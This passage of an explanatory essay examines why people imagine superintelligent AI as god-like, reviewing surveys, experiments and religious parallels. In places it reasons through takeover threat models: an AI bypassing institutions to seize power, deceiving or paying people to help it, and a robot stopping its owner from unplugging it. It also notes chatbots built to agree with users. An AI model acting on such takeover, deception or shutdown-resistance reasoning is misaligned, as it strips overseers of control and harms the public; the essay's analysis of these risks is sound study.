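AI is still better at mathematics than at open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. An AI can attempt a proof thousands of times and have a computer check each attempt, but no computer can reliably judge whether a research question was worth asking. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. The management scholar Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a general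 intelligence with very uneven abilities.

An AI that was much better at some tasks than others could be dangerous long before it was god-like. We might expect it to become superhuman at hacking much sooner than at statecraft, because it can practise breaking into copies of the same software and check whether each attempt worked. Taking over a country is an open-ended task that depends on judgements about people, and an AI can't practise it many times first.

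### What institutions can slow down

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. Their example is medicine, where new drugs have to go through clinical trials that take years, so a superintelligence may not cure nearly all diseases as quickly as many people expect. If discovering a drug took four years and testing it took eight, an AI that discovered drugs instantly would only shorten the wait from twelve years to eight.

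They think people should also discuss whether regulators could test drugs faster, for example by doing more of the work in computer simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that even electricity and the internet count as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still change almost everything.

This argument is stronger against a rapid utopia than against a rapid disaster, because institutions slow down those who work through them. A drug company has to wait for a regulator's approval before it sells a cure, but someone releasing a computer virus does not. An AI trying to take power would avoid slow procedures wherever it could. Some would still get in its way, such as a bank's rule that two people must approve a large transfer. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against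 AI's risks.

In an introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith takes no side on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but writes that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way. AI is already superhuman in many respects, and he expects it to be far better than people in most or all of them soon. Even if AI's abilities only doubled every two years, with no explosion, they would increase about a hundredfold by 2040.

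Looking god-like is much easier than being a god. A person with a smartphone would have looked god-like to a medieval farmer, but couldn't have made it rain.

### How much power would a conflict take?

An AI doesn't need god-like power to come into conflict with people. One that predicts the weather no better than we can might still shut down a country's power grid in winter. Omohundro's chess robot only has to be able to stop its owner from unplugging it. Fearon's reasons for war hold when neither side can be sure of winning, and Goldstein applies them to AIs about as powerful as humanity.

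Great harm doesn't require intelligence. The smallpox virus killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Humans have also seized power without superhuman abilities. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had thousands of soldiers nearby. Pizarro had steel and horses, and an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire. He later gained many local allies. An AI might also need only a few large advantages and a divided opponent.

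Other predictions require much more power. An AI could take everything from people only if it could do without their labour. To be nearly certain of winning, it would need an answer to almost anything people might try. Ending disease and ageing quickly would also require a lot of power, because it depends on the slow experiments that Kelly described.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano expects very rapid progress in AI before then, but that progress wouldn't make chip factories or cargo ships much faster. If each chip takes three months to make, an AI could make, test and improve a design at most four times in 12 months. Any takeover that soon would have to rely mostly on existing machines and on people the AI had paid, persuaded or deceived into helping it.

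## Why do people so readily picture a god or an alien?

People often imagine a superintelligence as a god or an alien, even though an AI could do great harm with far less power than a god has and today's language models learned from human writing. Some of the reasons have little to do with the technology, and the first is how people define superintelligence.

### A definition that is partway to a god

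*Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020) cites Randall Reed, who reduces the traditional idea of a single God to unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere. A machine that fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would know far more than any person, and it could be in many places at once if copies ran in thousands of data centres. Its power is less certain, since thinking alone doesn't provide it. But someone who imagines a mind that knows almost everything can easily start to imagine that it can do almost anything.

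Bostrom's definition compares the machine only with humans, though. A machine could be far better than people and still be far from all-knowing, just as the best chess programs beat every human and still lose to one another.

People also expect a god to have more than ability. Singler quotes Mitchell Howe on an imagined AI called the Sysop, short for "systems operator". Howe thought it was a poor match for God because it would not want worship, could not claim to have created the universe, and would take orders from mortals.

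The image of an alien follows even more directly from the definition, since an artificial mind is not a human one. Bostrom compared AI with extraterrestrials to stop readers from assuming it would want what people want. The comparison helps, but it also brings to mind the aliens in films, who often invade.

### Why researchers study the extreme case

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says some experts think people are unlikely to lose control of AI but still want to study the possibility because it would be so bad. Suppose one kind of accident has a 50% chance of killing a thousand people, and another has a 1% chance of killing a billion. The first would kill 500 people on average and the second ten million. A researcher who wants to save lives should probably work on the second, even while expecting it never to happen.

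Readers can then mistake the amount of writing about a disaster for its probability. An engineer may spend a career on dam failures without thinking that the local dam is about to burst. Of the 111 experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but someone can agree with that and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

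A god-like AI is also easier to reason about. Tarsney found that an AI close to total control is more predictable than one with many rivals, so theorists who want clear results have another reason to write about the god-like kind.

*The tyranny of the god scenario* (Wulfsohn, 2018), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes how one imagined future can dominate someone's thinking. In the "god scenario", an intelligence explosion suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity. Wulfsohn would have put the scenario's probability at much less than 50%, but thought about little else. Slower progress, or a superintelligence under human control, "felt much less real". Even a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection reminded Wulfsohn how helpless people might be beside a greater mind.

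Wulfsohn attributes the god-like picture of AI to a taste for science fiction, a professional habit of worrying about improbable but serious threats, and an emotional attachment to intelligence, which was a large part of Wulfsohn's own self-esteem. People who value intelligence that highly may find it easy to believe that enough of it could achieve anything.

The scenario stopped dominating Wulfsohn's thinking when Wulfsohn began research that required thinking concretely about other futures. Wulfsohn also came to feel better able to help in those futures, and so wanted them to be more likely. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that surveys asking people how likely they think a scenario is can miss some of its influence on them.

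### Do people really connect AI with gods?

In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) tested the connection in two experiments in France. In the first, 76 psychology students rated gods, AI, robots, humans and animals on questions such as whether they could trust each one to protect them. The students rated AI and robots very similarly, and rated gods more like these machines than like humans or animals. The link between machines and gods was much stronger for anger and disappointment than for positive feelings. But Spatola and Urbanska had adapted the questions from a scale of attitudes to God, which limited the similarities and differences they could find.

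In the second, less direct experiment, 49 people saw a word or phrase flash on a screen for a quarter of a second, then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a real word. Some of the real words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and others were neutral, such as "silhouette". People usually recognise a word faster if they have just seen something related to it. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

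| What flashed up first | Religious words | Neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 603 | 662 | 59 |
| AI or robots | 593 | 652 | 59 |
| Humans or animals | 645 | 653 | 8 |
| An unrelated phrase | 660 | 662 | 2 |

In a small experiment, references to AI or robots sped up people's recognition of religious words as much as references to gods did. The effect is surprisingly large for so few participants, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

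Spatola and Urbanska also suggest that people may group gods and machines together as things that are "not like me". That would explain the students' ratings, but it fits the second experiment less well, because not being human wouldn't by itself make "sanctuary" easier to recognise.

Few people choose a god when they can compare AI to anything. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10% compared it to a tool and another 10% to a brain. Another 4% chose genies or other magical beings, and only 1% (141 answers) chose gods, though that share was rising. None of the 20 main groups of metaphors was about extraterrestrials.

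Over time, the respondents compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. The general public therefore seems to have increasingly pictured AI as a person rather than an alien. But the respondents were describing the AI they knew, not a superintelligence, and might have answered a question about the future differently.

### A clever machine as a good machine

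People may also expect a superintelligence to be good. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 people in Britain. In one, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Each began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough. Myers and Everett defined "intelligence" for participants as instrumental rationality.

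Participants still expected greater intelligence to bring better motives. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of how much each agent cared about helping others, avoiding harm and being fair rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI. They also expected both to understand morality better, which is easier to defend because a more intelligent agent can learn more about what people consider wrong.

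Greater intelligence made OmegaAI seem slightly less dangerous in that study but more dangerous in another, even though participants in both trusted it more. Many people seem able to picture a machine that is both kinder and more frightening, which is also how many believers think of God.

The results show that most people don't naturally think in terms of the orthogonality thesis. As Myers and Everett point out, the thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes.

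### Old stories about the end of the world

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) traces much of the picture to religion. He compares ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

| | Ancient writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Evil makes good people suffer | Human bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
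| What will soon end it | God | Advancing technology |
| Where people will live | A new kingdom, in glorified bodies | Cyberspace, as software |
| The dead | They will rise again | Computers will simulate them in detail |

Both groups treat the change as inevitable. Most of the modern authors reject the God of the Bible, though Kurzweil calls the work a "spiritual quest".

Some of these similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, since a diet advertisement also describes a miserable present, a turning point and a happy future. But a promise to bring back the dead is much more specific, and it is hard to believe that writers who grew up around Christianity came up with it without any religious influence.

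Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto allows spiritual power to exist in made objects as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton. So people can treat a machine as sacred without expecting it to end the world. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, so we can't tell from this contrast how much of the American picture comes from religion.

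Science fiction popularized these ideas and made them darker. Moravec thought antisocial software would sell badly and companies would soon stop making it. The novelist Charles Stross instead imagined domineering machines that use uploaded human minds as money. It is hard to build a plot around machines that keep everyone happy, so readers probably encounter more hostile AIs in fiction than they would if novelists were trying to forecast accurately.

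### Blessings, prayers and demons

People use religious language even about software that nobody thinks is superintelligent. Singler collected 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 that contained the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". The most popular quoted a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft who was having a good day because the app kept sending work. Others came from people whose videos had suddenly found an audience. Singler classed only 15 of the tweets as specifically religious, and some of those were jokes. The algorithms weren't especially clever, but they controlled how much work or attention people got in ways that nobody outside the companies could see.

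*Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. Some users hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, and others feared that AI would produce the Antichrist. Some described consulting ChatGPT as if it were an oracle. One joked about always being polite to it so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me".

We can't tell from the study how common such views are, because the team searched for phrases such as "AI god" and "pray to AI". It also used a language model to pick out the "religious or spiritual points" in each text, and that instruction might lead a model to label an ordinary request for advice as religious. But the posts do show that hopes of salvation and fears of doom appear in the same forums.

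Chatbots can encourage this way of thinking. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* (2025), Singler attributes it to "a combination of design choices and the human tendency to deify". Companies want people to keep using their products, so many chatbots are always available and agree with almost everything. Chatbots have also learned from religious texts, so a user who steers the conversation towards the divine will get fluent answers. The two copies of Claude ended up discussing cosmic unity without a user steering them.

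Company leaders add to the religious vocabulary. In 2014 Musk said that "with AI we risk summoning the demon", and Singler notes that some people took this literally. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has used similar language to try to calm such fears. TechRadar reported that he said no researcher had any reasonable ability to create "god AI", but according to PC Gamer he also guessed that it would exist someday. Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* that Huang has used that phrase about executives who warn of an AI apocalypse.

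### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

None of this shows that the picture is wrong. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of later experiments, and its origin in a daydream doesn't count against it.

Reed accepts that older ideas of God shape how people see AI, but argues that a superintelligence might actually gain god-like power. Singler thinks this argument overlooks how much such scenarios are products of an apocalyptic culture. Both could be right, since people in that culture have predicted the end of the world for two thousand years and could eventually predict a real danger.

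The origin of a belief matters more when people treat its popularity as evidence. If people would imagine god-like machines whether or not anyone could build one, we can learn almost nothing about whether such machines are possible from how many people imagine them. A belief's origin can also explain why someone feels more certain than the arguments justify, as Wulfsohn did.

One way to check whether an argument depends on imagining a god is to remove the god and see what is left. Omohundro's chess robot would still have a reason to stop people from unplugging it. But anyone who says that people would have no chance against a superintelligence would have to explain how it would get its factories and defeat every attempt to stop it. Rao's complaint that people imagine "super" versions of human traits applies much more to that claim than to Omohundro's.

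Hopes about AI need the same check. A machine would need information about the dead to simulate them, and most people who have ever lived left almost none, so a computer couldn't restore them as a god could. Someone who hopes that AI will end ageing also has a personal reason to believe it will happen within their lifetime.

### The harmless tool

The idea that AI is just a tool has similar sources. People have used tools all their lives, so a calculator comes to mind at least as easily as a god. Calling AI a tool also assumes part of the answer, because a tool by definition has no plans of its own. People who study how offices use chatbots will mostly see AI behaving like a tool, just as people who study catastrophes mostly read about catastrophes.

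Embarrassment also favours the view of AI as a tool, because people who call it a tool don't risk having their judgement doubted. Wulfsohn was put off the god scenario most by how outlandish it sounded, and hesitated to mention it to people who might think less of Wulfsohn's judgement.

Financial interests also help spread the image. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Jensen Huang calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and "science fiction", and suggests that some companies talk about safety because they want regulations that favour them. Critics have said the same about Anthropic and OpenAI. But Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so it gains if governments aren't afraid of AI. Huang has also complained that talk of doom scares people away from investing.

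These motives don't make Huang wrong, any more than Anthropic's make its warnings wrong. But showing that nobody can build a god doesn't show that AI is harmless.
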